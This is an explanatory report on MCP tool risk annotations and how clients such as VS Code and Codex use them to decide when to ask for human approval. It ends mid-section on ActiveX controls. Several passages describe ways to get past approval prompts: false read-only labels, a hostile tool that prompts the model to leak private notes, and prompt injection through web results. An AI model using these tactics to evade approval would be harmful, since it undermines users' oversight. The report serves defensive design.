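# Risk labels on AI agent tools and their use in deciding when to ask for approval

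## Tools, approval prompts and the four labels

An AI agent is a program in which a language model does a task by taking actions, such as searching a mailbox or editing a file. The model only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are functions that other software runs for it. Much of that software comes from people who had no part in building the agent. Risk labels are true-or-false statements about what a tool can do, for example whether it only reads data or can also delete it. An application can use them to decide when an agent must ask a person for permission.

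The labels in this report are part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools. In MCP, a server is the program that offers tools, and its developer writes their names, descriptions and labels. The client is the application the user works in. It runs the model, forwards the model's tool calls to the server, and applies the approval policy, which is the rule for which calls run immediately, which need a person's consent and which are blocked. An approval prompt is the dialog that pauses a call until someone allows or refuses it.

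### The path of a tool call

Before the model chooses a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back a list of tools. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, which formally describes the arguments the tool accepts. An entry may also have an `annotations` field, which holds the labels, known in MCP as "tool annotations".

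The client then gives the model a set of tools, and the model chooses among them using their names, descriptions and schemas. The labels are meant for use outside the model. According to *Add documentation for tool annotations*, an early piece of project documentation, one of their purposes is to help the user interface "without affecting model context".

When the user makes a request, the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can do this without the user naming any tool. The client applies the approval policy before sending the proposed call to the server. It looks up the labels that came with the tool list and may use them to decide whether to run the call, prompt the user or block it.

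If the call goes ahead, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server runs the function and returns a result. The client passes the result to the model, which may answer the user or choose another tool. If it chooses another tool, the client applies its policy again.

The `tools/call` request has no place for a label. The developer writes a tool's label before anyone knows the arguments, so the same label covers every call, whether it deletes an empty draft or a year of diary entries. Labels can also go out of date during use. A server may change its tool list at any time, and it notifies only clients that have subscribed to changes. Each list comes with a time limit for keeping a copy (five minutes in the specification's weather example), and a client with an old copy applies old labels.

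The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends an approval step but does not require one. A person should always be able to deny a call, and clients should ask for confirmation of "sensitive operations" and show the user the arguments before sending them. The page with these recommendations does not define "sensitive" and leaves the design of the interaction to each client. Someone therefore has to decide which calls are sensitive, and the labels are the only standard fields in a tool's definition that describe its effects in a form a program can act on directly.

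A server can also send the user questions, through a feature called elicitation. The server returns a request for more input instead of a finished result. The client shows the question, collects the answer and sends the call again with the answer attached. A question such as "Delete 40 notes?" can look much like an approval prompt on screen. But an approval prompt comes from the client before it sends the call, while an elicitation question comes after the call has reached the server. The server's developer decides whether to ask that question and how to word it.

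### What each label means

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has four labels. The definitions below follow its July 2026 schema, published in *v2026_07_28*, which formally describes the protocol's messages.

| Label | True | False | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | It may modify it | false |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive updates | It makes only additive updates | true |
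| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | Repeating it may have a further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities | Its domain is closed | true |

"Read-only" has a strict definition in *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its C# toolkit. The label excludes any tool that creates, updates or deletes data "in any system". Taken literally, that rules out a search tool that saves each query to the user's history.

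"Destructive" has a narrower meaning in the schema than in ordinary speech, because it is contrasted with "additive". An additive update leaves all existing data in place, so the label is a poor guide to how much harm a call can do. A tool that overwrites a note to fix a comma is destructive, while a tool that emails the whole company is arguably additive, since it creates messages and removes none. A client that prompts only for destructive tools would let the email go out without asking.

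An operation is "idempotent" if running it several times has the same effect as running it once. This matters most when a connection drops and the client cannot tell whether its request got through. If the tool is idempotent, the client can safely send the request again.

The destructive and idempotent labels are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a read-only tool changes nothing, however many times it is called. Only ten of the four labels' sixteen possible combinations therefore differ in meaning, two for read-only tools and eight for the rest. For the same reason, a client should check `readOnlyHint` first. If a developer marks a tool read-only and leaves out `destructiveHint`, the missing field defaults to true, so a client that checks `destructiveHint` first will warn the user about a harmless read.

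`openWorldHint` applies to every tool, including read-only ones. The schema's examples are web search, which is open, and a memory tool, which is closed. In a blog post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers explain that the other three labels mostly help a client decide whether to ask before a call, whereas `openWorldHint` matters just as much after the call. A web page returned by an open-world tool may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted for the model to follow as an instruction. The maintainers add that the meaning of "external" depends on the deployment, and can be outside the company network or outside the user's own machine.

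The same post pairs each label with something a client might do:

- for a read-only tool, skip the confirmation dialog;
- for a destructive tool, show a warning first;
- for an idempotent tool, retry after a failure;
- for an open-world tool, check the output for untrusted content.

### A worked example

Take a small server for personal notes with four tools. `list_notes` returns the titles of the user's notes, `create_note` adds a note, `delete_note` removes one and `web_search` looks things up online. The server's entry for `delete_note` could look like this:

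```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "description": "Remove one note, given its id",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "note_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["note_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The full set of labels is below. Values in brackets have no meaning, because the tool is read-only.

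| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | true | (false) | (true) | false |
| `create_note` | false | false | false | false |
| `delete_note` | false | true | true | false |
| `web_search` | true | (false) | (true) | true |
| Any of these without labels | false | true | false | true |

A developer could leave out the bracketed values, but some prefer to fill in every value. In *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message* (2026), the contributor olaservo set all four labels on each of the 18 tools in MCP's demonstration server, where previously only one tool had any.

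`create_note` is additive, since existing notes stay as they were. It is not idempotent, because sending the same text twice leaves two copies.

`delete_note` is both destructive and idempotent. It is destructive because a call with `note_id` "n7" deletes that note, and idempotent because repeating the call changes nothing further. The second call may well return an error message, but the idempotent label concerns effects on the data, not the reply. The developers of the web framework Nuxt give the same reason for labelling a `delete-user` tool this way in their MCP toolkit. Whether the tool is idempotent depends on how it identifies its target. If `delete_note` took a position in the list instead of an id, two calls to delete the third note would remove two different notes, and the idempotent label would be false.

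Now suppose a client trusts this server, runs read-only tools at once, prompts for everything else and adds a warning for destructive tools. The user asks the agent to clear out old shopping lists. The model calls `list_notes`, which runs without a prompt. It then proposes `delete_note` with the id of one list, and the client shows a prompt with a warning. The label triggered the prompt, but the user needs to see the arguments to judge whether this is the right note.

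If the developer had written no labels, the client should give all four tools MCP's cautious defaults, shown in the last row of the table. It would treat each tool as able to make changes, destructive, unsafe to repeat and open-world, so the user would get a destructive-action warning just for listing note titles.

The client is responsible for applying the default, and this is easy to get wrong. In MCP's Python toolkit, a missing label reaches the client as `None`, Python's empty value, which an `if` test treats as false. A programmer who writes a plain `if` test on `destructive_hint` will treat unlabelled tools as non-destructive, the opposite of the schema's default. The maintainers report that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

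Each label defaults to the worst case, so setting one can make a tool look safer but never riskier. A client that applies the defaults properly already assumes that `delete_note` is destructive, so adding `destructiveHint: true` has no effect. Adding `readOnlyHint: true` to `list_notes` removes an approval prompt. If a label that makes a tool look safer is false, the user loses a chance to refuse.

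### The trust rule

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification addresses false reassurances in one sentence: "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." In such documents, a capitalised MUST by convention marks a requirement and a capitalised SHOULD a recommendation.

The schema's wording is more practical, because it covers what a client does, whereas the capitalised rule covers which labels a client may trust. Under the schema, clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on labels from untrusted servers, though the "should" is in lower case. *Add documentation for tool annotations* is looser in one place, where it warns only against making security-critical decisions based "solely" on labels. Under that wording, a client could count an unknown server's label as one piece of evidence among several, which the schema seems to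 rule out.

Neither the rule nor the schema includes a test for whether a server is trusted. A server's name can't serve as that test, since the documentation for *mcp_types*, the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit, describes the identity a server sends as self-reported and unverified, suitable for display, logging and debugging but never for security. Trust has to be based on something else, such as the address the client connects to or an administrator's decision. According to the protocol's maintainers, most clients treat any installed server as trusted. A user who installs a stranger's notes server in such a client also agrees, probably without realising it, to let the stranger's labels determine which prompts appear.

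The word "Hint" in every field name reflects the same limit. The schema does not guarantee that the fields, including a tool's display title, describe the tool's behaviour faithfully. MCP has no step that compares a label with the server's code. The client receives only the tool's entry in the list and the results of calls, and it has no access to the function itself when the server runs on someone else's machine. The maintainers give the example of a server that marks a tool read-only and deletes the user's files anyway. Honest developers can produce false labels too. The notes server's developer might one day make `list_notes` delete expired notes each time it runs and forget to change the label. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised the problem during the original review, when he asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust.

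The labels first appeared in the Model Context Protocol specification's revision of 26 March 2025. That revision has the trust rule in its current wording, and project documentation from the following weeks has the same four defaults as today. Among other changes, the revision of 28 July 2026 removed the opening handshake and sessions, so each request is now sent independently (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But its schema has the same four labels with the same defaults, and the official list of changes since the previous revision, the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, has no entry for the labels or the trust rule.

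The protocol's contributors have not settled whether these four labels are enough. Several proposals would add new ones, and a Model Context Protocol interest group is responsible for assessing both the proposals and the existing labels.

### Who should rate a tool

The server's developer supplies all four labels. The developer knows the code best, but may be careless, dishonest or unknown to the user. The client's makers could classify tools themselves. They control the approval policy and are accountable to the user, but for most tools they have little more than a name, a description and a schema to judge by. The operator of a registry (a catalogue of servers) or an administrator at the user's workplace could also assess the risk. Either can review a server once on behalf of many people, but the developer can change the server the next day. When an agent is about to call `delete_note`,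 whose assessment of the risk should decide whether a person is asked for approval?

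## The case for acting on labels from trusted servers

Hungerford, Morrow and Chang argued on the Model Context Protocol blog in March 2026 that a client can use risk labels from a server's developer if it has good reason to trust the server. They accept that labels can't enforce anything, and they advise client developers to rely on deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions, for safety guarantees. But they argue that a label from a known server can help a client decide which calls a person should review.

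### Prompts, degrees of trust and policy engines

Hungerford, Morrow and Chang's first example is a user who asks an agent to clean up old files. The agent picks a `delete_file` tool, which is labeled destructive, so the client lists the files in a dialog before any are deleted. A read-only tool from the same trusted server might run without a dialog. They say this is the most common use of labels today.

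Each label has a matching client action, and some of these actions depend more than others on the label being true. Skipping the approval dialog for a tool labeled read-only depends completely on the label being true. Retrying a tool labeled idempotent after a failure is also risky, since a false label on `create_note` could lead to duplicate notes.

When set to true, the other two labels lead to extra precautions. The client warns the user before a destructive call, or it checks an open-world tool's output and flags that the call crosses a trust boundary. If the label is wrong, this wastes a little time. But a client that follows MCP's cautious defaults already takes these precautions for unlabelled tools, so the two labels change its behaviour only when the developer sets them to false. For that client, all four labels work by removing a precaution, so there needs to be a reason to trust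 them.

Hungerford, Morrow and Chang want clients to trust some servers more than others. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can base policy on their labels, while labels from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". Few clients make this distinction, which the three call a design opportunity. Users of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, can now make it manually. MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Codex* dates server-level approval defaults for custom servers to April 2026. A sample configuration in *The Writes Mode* (2026), an article about Codex, has a looser approval setting for GitHub's tools than for a database's.

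Labels can also limit which tools an agent gets. In March 2026 no MCP client let users filter tools by label. The nearest equivalent was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had switched on. Developers who build their own agents have more options, such as a filter in OpenAI's API that allows only tools labeled read-only, according to the API definitions on docs.rs, a documentation site.

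The most ambitious use of labels is in a policy engine, a program that checks each call against a set of rules. One sample rule would block open-world tools in any session that has already accessed private data. The authors argue that labels needn't be perfectly reliable here, because the engine can check them against other signals. In *Deep Dive*, Dumbris (2026) describes a gateway called MCPProxy that works roughly this way. It uses labels to sort tools into read, write and destructive permission levels, and combines the result with agent tokens and a check on the agent's intent.

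Other signals help only if they don't depend on the same label. Codex has an automatic reviewer, a separate agent that can approve or refuse calls in the user's place. But it evaluates only actions that already need approval, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, so a false label that removes the prompt also removes the review. Codex also has settings, listed in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, that block an app's tools if they are labeled destructive or open-world. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, another article about Codex, notes that a write tool gets past this block if its developer wrongly labels it read-only and sets no destructive label.

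Hungerford, Morrow and Chang also argue that hints work best when they stay useful even if some servers get them wrong. A tool's display title easily meets this standard, since the worst result is a bad name on the screen. The read-only label meets it less easily. They write that a client can't act on the label when it comes from an untrusted server, because the client has to believe it before skipping a dialog. They also suggest that a proposed label belongs in an enforcement layer if it is valuable only when true. By that test, a client that uses `readOnlyHint` to turn off a prompt is treating it as something close to a contract, while one that uses it to group tools in a menu is treating it as a hint.

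The case for acting on labels can still hold against this objection if it is judged over many calls. A label that is usually right spares the user many approval prompts, and each time it is wrong, the user loses one chance to refuse. That trade is reasonable where the user can undo the damage or another control limits it, but not for a tool that can wipe a production database.

### Why not prompt for everything?

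A client could avoid the trust problem by prompting for every call, but the usual objection is that people stop reading the prompts. Suppose an agent tidying up notes makes 17 calls to list or search them and three to delete them. If the client always prompts, the user sees 20 dialogs and may be clicking "allow" out of habit by the time a deletion comes up. If it uses labels, it can prompt for only the three deletions.

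Users can also turn prompts off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, until OpenAI added the automatic reviewer in April 2026, Codex users had to choose between a default mode with frequent approvals and a Full Access mode with less friction and less oversight. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang write that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. An imperfect label looks much better if the realistic alternative to a label-based policy is no prompts at all.

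*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired 269 destructive tools, sampled from servers in MCP's official registry, with 25 open-source applications. By default, 60.7% of the weighted pairs had no enforced approval. The paper estimates that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked for approval except when a tool was labelled read-only or non-destructive.

The remaining 5.4% are mostly wrong labels, though some may be correct. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but MCP's definition covers only updates that aren't additive, so a developer who sets `destructiveHint` to false on an email tool may be following the schema.

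The drawback is that users would see more prompts. Among tools that the researchers' filter had flagged but that turned out not to be destructive, the user would be asked in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. The filter mostly skipped tools whose names start with "get" or "list", so these figures leave out many ordinary reads. Labels reduce prompts only where developers have written them, and a client that follows the cautious defaults will keep asking about unlabeled tools.

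The practical argument also relies on developers knowing their own code. A client couldn't tell from the name `sync_notes`, for example, whether the tool uploads copies of notes or overwrites the originals. Developers also have an incentive to supply this information, because their users then get fewer interruptions. In December 2025 a contributor labelled all 66 tools of one server so that clients such as Claude Code could approve reads automatically, and a maintainer merged the change the same day (bryankthompson, 2025, *feat: Add MCP tool annotations to all tools*).

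Knowing the code doesn't guarantee a correct label, however, because the developer also has to interpret MCP's definitions. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* labels every tool on the company's server open-world because they all reach Outreach's backend. Another developer might call the company's own database a closed domain, and the schema doesn't clearly rule out either reading. Even guides to the labels contain mistakes. The sample labels in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* mark deleting a user as unsafe to repeat and sending a webhook (an automatic message to another system) as safe to repeat. Nuxt's developers correctly label deleting a user as safe to repeat. Sending a webhook normally isn't, because the other system receives the message twice.

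### The VS Code and Codex rules

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, checks the read-only label before each call in its Local harness, the older of its systems for running agents. If the label is true, the call runs. Otherwise, the user gets a prompt. Yao and colleagues, who used AI coding agents to trace each client's source code, found one other exemption from the prompt, for servers that run in a sandbox. After the call, the open-world label affects whether the user has to confirm the result, according to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*.

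This rule will end in February 2027, when Microsoft removes the Local harness. In its replacement, the Copilot harness, approval depends on the session's permissions, the organisation's policy and earlier approvals. The guide tells server developers not to assume that a read-only label bypasses approval: "Tool annotations describe behavior, not permission grants." The best-known client that skips prompts for read-only tools is therefore moving to a system that doesn't guarantee it will skip them.

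Codex uses three of the four labels. By default, it skips the prompt only for tools labelled read-only and not destructive, and for tools labelled non-destructive and closed-world. The table shows both products' rules when the developer has set all three labels. "Run" means the call proceeds without a prompt.

| `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` | VS Code (Local harness) | Codex CLI (default) |
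|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | Run | Prompt |
| true | true | false | Run | Prompt |
| true | false | true | Run | Run |
| true | false | false | Run | Run |
| false | true | true | Prompt | Prompt |
| false | true | false | Prompt | Prompt |
| false | false | true | Prompt | Prompt |
| false | false | false | Prompt | Run |

The products disagree in three rows. In the top two, the labels contradict each other, because a read-only tool can't be destructive. Under MCP's schema, the destructive label has no meaning for read-only tools, and VS Code runs the call without asking. Codex did the same until February 2026, when *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* (colby-oai, 2026) made it always prompt when a tool is labeled destructive. This protects users from a careless developer but not from a dishonest one, who would leave the destructive label out.

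The bottom row covers tools that add data within a closed system, such as `create_note`. VS Code asks about every change, while Codex lets additions through if they stay inside the system. Codex asks about additions that reach outside, such as an email to the whole company, if the developer treats email as open-world.

#### Missing labels

Codex's treatment of missing labels has changed. The function in the February 2026 patch asked for approval only if a label was explicitly set to a risky value, so a tool with no labels ran without a prompt. By November, according to Yao and colleagues, Codex prompted unless labels put a tool in one of the two exempt groups, so unlabelled tools did get a prompt. *The Writes Mode*, from July, includes a table in which unlabelled tools still run without a prompt under the `auto` setting, though its text describes Codex as falling back on MCP's cautious defaults.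 The November account is newer and comes from the source code, so it is the better guide to current behaviour.

A tool with a read-only label and no destructive label should run in Codex without a prompt, because the February function checks for an explicit destructive label and OpenAI describes the override as applying when a tool "advertises" one. If Codex filled in MCP's default for the missing label, the tool would get a needless prompt.

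The two versions of Codex's rule give the same result in all eight rows of the table, but they create opposite incentives for developers. Under the February rule, a developer could avoid prompts by writing no labels. Adding labels could only produce more prompts, so a false label had no advantage over a missing one. Under the November rule, missing labels lead to a prompt, and developers can avoid it by adding labels. This is safer for the user when labels are missing, but it makes the accuracy of each label much more important.

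#### The notes server under each rule

Codex also has a stricter setting, `writes`, which OpenAI merged on 7 July 2026. According to *The Writes Mode*, Codex then runs tools that have a read-only label and no destructive label without asking, and asks for approval for everything else. Users also can't approve a tool for the whole session, so each change needs its own approval. The next table applies the rules to the notes server from the first section.

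| Tool | VS Code (Local harness) | Codex (default) | Codex (`writes`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | Run | Run | Run |
| `create_note` | Prompt | Run | Prompt |
| `delete_note` | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| `web_search` | Run, may ask about the result | Run | Run |
| Any of these without labels | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |

Yao and colleagues tested Codex with a similar server. They asked it to delete a note using a `delete_note` tool that had a destructive label and no other safeguard. Codex showed a dialog before the call reached the server, and cancelling it stopped the deletion. When no user was present to answer, Codex refused the call.

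If `list_notes` starts deleting expired notes but keeps its old label, all three rules will let it run without a prompt. `delete_note` is better protected in Codex. If the developer wrongly labeled it read-only, VS Code would stop prompting, but Codex would keep prompting until the developer also removed the destructive label or set it to false.

### What makes a server trusted?

Neither rule, as Yao and colleagues describe it, has a separate step for deciding whether to trust the server. Codex once used labels for approval only with its own built-in apps. A February 2026 change, *Adjust MCP tool approval handling for custom servers*, extended the check to any server a user adds. This gave users more prompts, because labels could only add them at the time. Labels now remove prompts, so the developer of any installed server can switch some of them off. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang concede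 this when they write that most clients treat installation itself as the trust signal.

Installing a server shows that the user wanted what it offers, but it is weak evidence that the server's labels are true. VS Code's registry links open a details page where the user can review a server's tools and permissions before installing it. But someone reading a list of tools mostly sees what the developer wrote about them, and can't compare a label with the code. The developer can also change the tools at any time after the user installs the server.

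A publisher's identity is somewhat better evidence, if the client can establish it. VS Code can look up a server in a registry by its exact name, such as `io.github.github/github-mcp-server` for GitHub's server. Knowing the publisher helps rule out impostors and gives users someone to complain to, and a well-known company has a lot to lose if it is caught labelling a delete tool read-only. All this makes deliberate lies less likely, but it does much less to prevent honest mistakes or unusual readings of the definitions. On that point, a published explanation such as Outreach's is more useful than the company's name, because it shows which meaning of "open-world" the developers had in mind.

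An allowlist adds a second person's decision, because an administrator chooses which servers can run. In a January 2026 example from the developers of *codex-core*, which contains Codex's main logic, the administrator's file allows a server named `hello_world` only if its launch command is `hello-world-mcp-v2`. Codex disables a server with the same name but a different command, along with a `docs` server that isn't on the list. This check confirms the launch command but doesn't verify the server's risk labels. The labels are more credible if the administrator compared them with the code before adding the server, but the allowlist entry doesn't show whether that happened.

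An allowlist entry that matches only a name and a command will also admit a new version of the program that starts with the same command, even if nobody has reviewed that version. The labels can be out of date too. According to MintMCP, Codex has reused tool lists from one session to the next since July 2026 unless a server opts out.

The best reason to trust a server's labels is that the company setting the approval policy also wrote the server. It can read each tool's code, test whether a tool labelled read-only changes anything, and require a correction before release. Its developers have little reason to deceive their colleagues. Mistakes are still possible, especially if the server is a thin wrapper around someone else's code, but the company can find and fix them.

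A standard label is also easiest to replace when one organisation runs both the client and the server. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang note that such an organisation could put its own risk ratings in `_meta`, a field for custom data. An off-the-shelf client won't recognise that private field, however, so the standard labels are most useful to a company that connects its own servers to a client such as Codex. The company can check the labels, and the client already supports them. A person who installs a stranger's server in the same client gets the same exemptions from prompts, though nobody may have checked the labels.

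## The case for ignoring labels from untrusted servers

A client can deny an untrusted server these exemptions by ignoring its labels and treating every tool on it as if the developer had written none. Two of the people who worked on the labels raised this idea before the labels entered the specification in March 2025.

### The original objections

Dumbris's *MCP Tool Annotations* credits Basil Hosmer of Anthropic with proposing the labels in pull request 185. MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers reviewed the proposal and agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Hungerford, Morrow and Chang quote the exchange on the Model Context Protocol blog.

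Hosmer, who had proposed the labels himself, took the objection further. He argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the display title. He thought this mattered most for annotations that "describe operational properties", such as whether a tool deletes data.

Hungerford, Morrow and Chang are less strict about titles than Hosmer. A false title does little harm in a menu, but in an approval prompt it may be the first thing the user reads. If a server gives its `delete_note` tool the title "Open note", someone could approve a deletion thinking it was a read. Hosmer's rule covers this case.

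According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the compromise was to call the labels hints, distrust them by default, and let each client decide how much to trust a particular server. Hosmer's rule still applied to untrusted servers, and clients could still use labels from trusted ones, but the compromise worked only because it didn't define "trusted".

The Model Context Protocol project's early documentation warns developers not to rely on labels for security decisions, but it also lists helping to build "intuitive interfaces for tool approval" among the labels' purposes. Deciding whether to ask before a deletion is usually a security decision, so a client developer could cite the same page to justify either using the labels for approval or ignoring them.

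*MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, by the developer gyorgy, applies the same objection to proposals for more detailed labels. One proposal would let a client that knows a call's arguments ask the server for new labels. This would help an honest developer describe a tool that sometimes reads and sometimes deletes, but a server that gives false labels in its tool list can also give false labels in the second answer.

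### What an untrusted label is worth

Because MCP's defaults assume an unlabeled tool is as risky as possible, a label can only make the client less careful. A dishonest developer benefits from that and can easily label a harmful tool read-only. Honest developers of read-only tools use the same label, though some never add it.

Suppose there are 1,000 tools from unknown servers, all with names that suggest they only read data, and one of them is hostile. The honest developers have labelled about half of the other 999 as read-only, and the hostile developer has done the same. About 1 in 500 of the labelled tools is then hostile, and none of the unlabelled ones is. A client that skips prompts only for labelled tools would therefore skip them for the hostile tool.

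Ignoring labels loses some information, because an honest server's labels can distinguish a tool that uploads notes from one that overwrites them. But the client can't tell which servers are honest by looking at their labels.

A dishonest developer also gains less from a skipped prompt than it may seem, because an approval prompt controls what the client sends to the server, not what the server's code does on its own. A server that runs on the user's computer, outside a sandbox, can delete files as soon as it starts, and a remote notes service can delete the notes it stores at any time. The main gain is access to the arguments the model sends. A hostile `search_help` tool could ask the model to include the user's private notes in each query, and if a read-only label led the client to skip the prompt, the user would not see the query before it was sent.

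Approval prompts are more useful against mistakes. Suppose an honest developer wrongly labels a deletion tool as read-only. The agent might misread a request, or follow a prompt injection in a web page, and delete something the user wanted to keep. Because of the false label, the user would have no chance to refuse. The case for ignoring untrusted labels therefore holds even if few server developers lie, since an unknown developer may be careless.

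### A one-sided rule

Completely ignoring a label makes sense when following it would reduce caution, but less sense when following it would increase caution. Few developers would falsely label their own tool as destructive, and if one did, the user would only see some unnecessary prompts.

This suggests that a client should let an untrusted label add a precaution but never remove one. The effect of this rule depends on what the client does by default.

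| Label from an untrusted server | Client that normally prompts | Client that normally runs calls |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Prompt | Run |
| `destructiveHint: true` | Prompt | Prompt |
| No labels | Prompt | Run |

The label changes the outcome only when the tool is labelled destructive and the client normally runs calls without asking. A read-only label has no effect, whether or not the client normally asks. For example, if an untrusted notes server labels `delete_note` as destructive, a client that normally runs calls without asking will ask before each deletion, but if the developer leaves the label out, the deletion runs without approval.

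To apply the rule, the permissive client has to distinguish a label the developer set to true from a missing one. If it filled in MCP's defaults, it would treat every unlabelled tool as destructive and would no longer be permissive.

Read literally, the schema's warning against basing decisions on untrusted labels covers even a decision to add an approval prompt. But the reason for the warning doesn't apply in that case, because a false "destructive" label can't make a client skip a precaution it would otherwise have taken.

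Codex's approval rule of February 2026 was close to the one-sided rule, since labels could only add approval prompts. It gave developers little reason to write even a true label, because the only effect was to interrupt their own users. The one-sided rule has the same weakness, so it catches only the destructive tools whose developers were conscientious enough to label them.

A hostile server could also abuse the rule by labelling all its tools destructive, so that the user gets used to clicking "allow". The client can limit the damage by naming the server in each prompt and offering to disable that server.

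### When skipping a prompt pays

Both arguments so far leave out the time a user loses by having to approve every harmless search. If the risk is small enough, asking for approval isn't worth the interruption. A simple inequality gives the threshold.

Let *q* be the chance that a call is harmful despite its read-only label. Let *s* be the chance that a user who sees a prompt would stop a harmful call, *L* the loss if the call goes ahead, and *c* the cost of showing the prompt, mostly in the user's time. On average, a prompt prevents a loss of *q* × *s* × *L*. Skipping it pays only if

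*q* × *s* × *L* < *c*

The figures in the rest of this discussion are invented. Suppose a harmful call costs $5,000 and a prompted user would stop half of such calls. Suppose also that a prompt costs $0.05, which is five seconds of work for someone paid $36 an hour. A prompt then saves an average of $2,500 when a call is harmful, so the limit for *q* is $0.05 / $2,500, or 1 in 50,000.

That is a demanding standard, but *q* can be much lower than the share of labels that are wrong, because most calls to a wrongly labelled tool may do no serious damage. If 1 in 100 read-only labels were false, and 1 in 500 calls to the falsely labelled tools caused the $5,000 loss, *q* would be exactly 1 in 50,000. A measured error rate for MCP labels therefore has to be multiplied by how often calls to mislabelled tools cause that loss before it can be used in the inequality.

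A client also cannot easily learn *q* from experience. To be 95% confident that *q* is below 1 in 50,000, it would need about 150,000 calls in a row without harm. Even then, the result would hold only if the server stayed the same, and a dishonest developer can wait until after those calls to make the server harmful. Confidence in an unknown server therefore has to come from something other than its record.

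The limit is much looser when less is at stake.

| Loss from a harmful call | Users stop half of harmful calls | Users stop 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5 |
| $500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

Even a label from an untrusted server might be good enough if the worst the tool can do is ruin a shopping list. But the client can't rely on the label to establish that the possible loss is small. It has to check what the server can access, such as whether it has a password to the user's notes or can only retrieve weather forecasts.

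#### Users who approve without reading

The right-hand column describes users who approve nearly everything. With a $5,000 loss, *q* now only has to be below 1 in 5,000, so the client can skip prompts based on a label ten times less reliable. The threshold is looser because prompting these users prevents less harm, so they lose less when the prompt is skipped. If users never stopped a harmful call, every prompt would waste their time, however bad the labels were.

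This weakens the case for ignoring labels, but it doesn't make the calls safe. At the limit of 1 in 5,000, each call without a prompt has an expected loss of $1. A prompt lowers the expected loss to $0.95 but adds $0.05 for the interruption, so the total is the same. The client would do better to block the call or restrict what the tool can reach.

The number of prompts can also affect how carefully people read them. Take the agent from the previous section that makes 17 reads and three deletions. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 deletions is harmful, and that adding prompts for the reads makes the user less attentive, so that they stop a quarter of harmful calls instead of half. The extra prompts then cost $0.85 in time and an average of $3.75 in harmful deletions that the user would otherwise have caught, for a total of $4.60. They are worth it only if more than about 1 in 4,600 reads is harmful,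 compared with 1 in 50,000 if they did not make the user less attentive.

The inequality therefore supports ignoring untrusted labels most strongly when a call could do serious damage and prompts are rare enough that people read them. A client that ignores labels weakens its own protection if it shows so many prompts that users stop reading them.

### ActiveX controls that vouched for themselves

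The argument also includes a prediction that once software rewards a label, developers will write it to get the reward, and it will become less accurate. MCP clients already reward `readOnlyHint` in ways other than showing fewer prompts. According to Dumbris, Claude Code runs tools labelled read-only in parallel, at roughly twice the rate of others. ChatGPT's developer mode shows a "READ" badge for tools labelled read-only and a "WRITE" badge for unlabelled ones.

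Two older tests of this prediction come from web browsers. The first involves ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could run in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser. They had no sandbox and could do anything the user could.

A digital signature could show who had made a control, but a program that is safe when its owner uses it may be dangerous when someone else does. *Scripting Security Hazards*, a help page for Microsoft's developers, gives the example of Microsoft Word, which a malicious script could use to delete files. Microsoft therefore required controls to "vouch for their ability to be safely scripted". A developer did this by marking the control "safe for scripting", usually through an entry that the control added to the Windows registry during installation.

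The mark was a promise that a web page's script could do no damage with the control, whatever commands the script sent and in whatever order. The browser's scripting system didn't check whether the promise was true. Microsoft's *Script and IE Security Part Two* explains that the system created only objects "which claim to be safe", and was built on the assumption that anyone who installed an object had chosen to trust it. Many MCP clients are built on the same assumption about installed servers.

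The default was cautious, as in MCP. Microsoft's *Not safe not dangerous* (2008) describes a control with a command that could write files to the user's disk. Because the control lacked the mark, a web page couldn't use that command in Internet Explorer's default configuration. As with `readOnlyHint`, the developer's own statement would have removed the protection.

#### The wrongly marked controls

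In August 1999, Microsoft (1999) issued a security bulletin about two controls that should not have had the mark. One, scriptlet.typelib, was a tool for software developers that could create or change files on the user's computer. The other, Eyedog, was part of Windows' diagnostic software. It could read information about the computer, and it had a buffer overrun, a programming error that attackers could exploit.

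Any web page or HTML email could use scriptlet.typelib to write files with no warning from the browser, according to the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. The center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) reports that a virus called KAK widely exploited the control.

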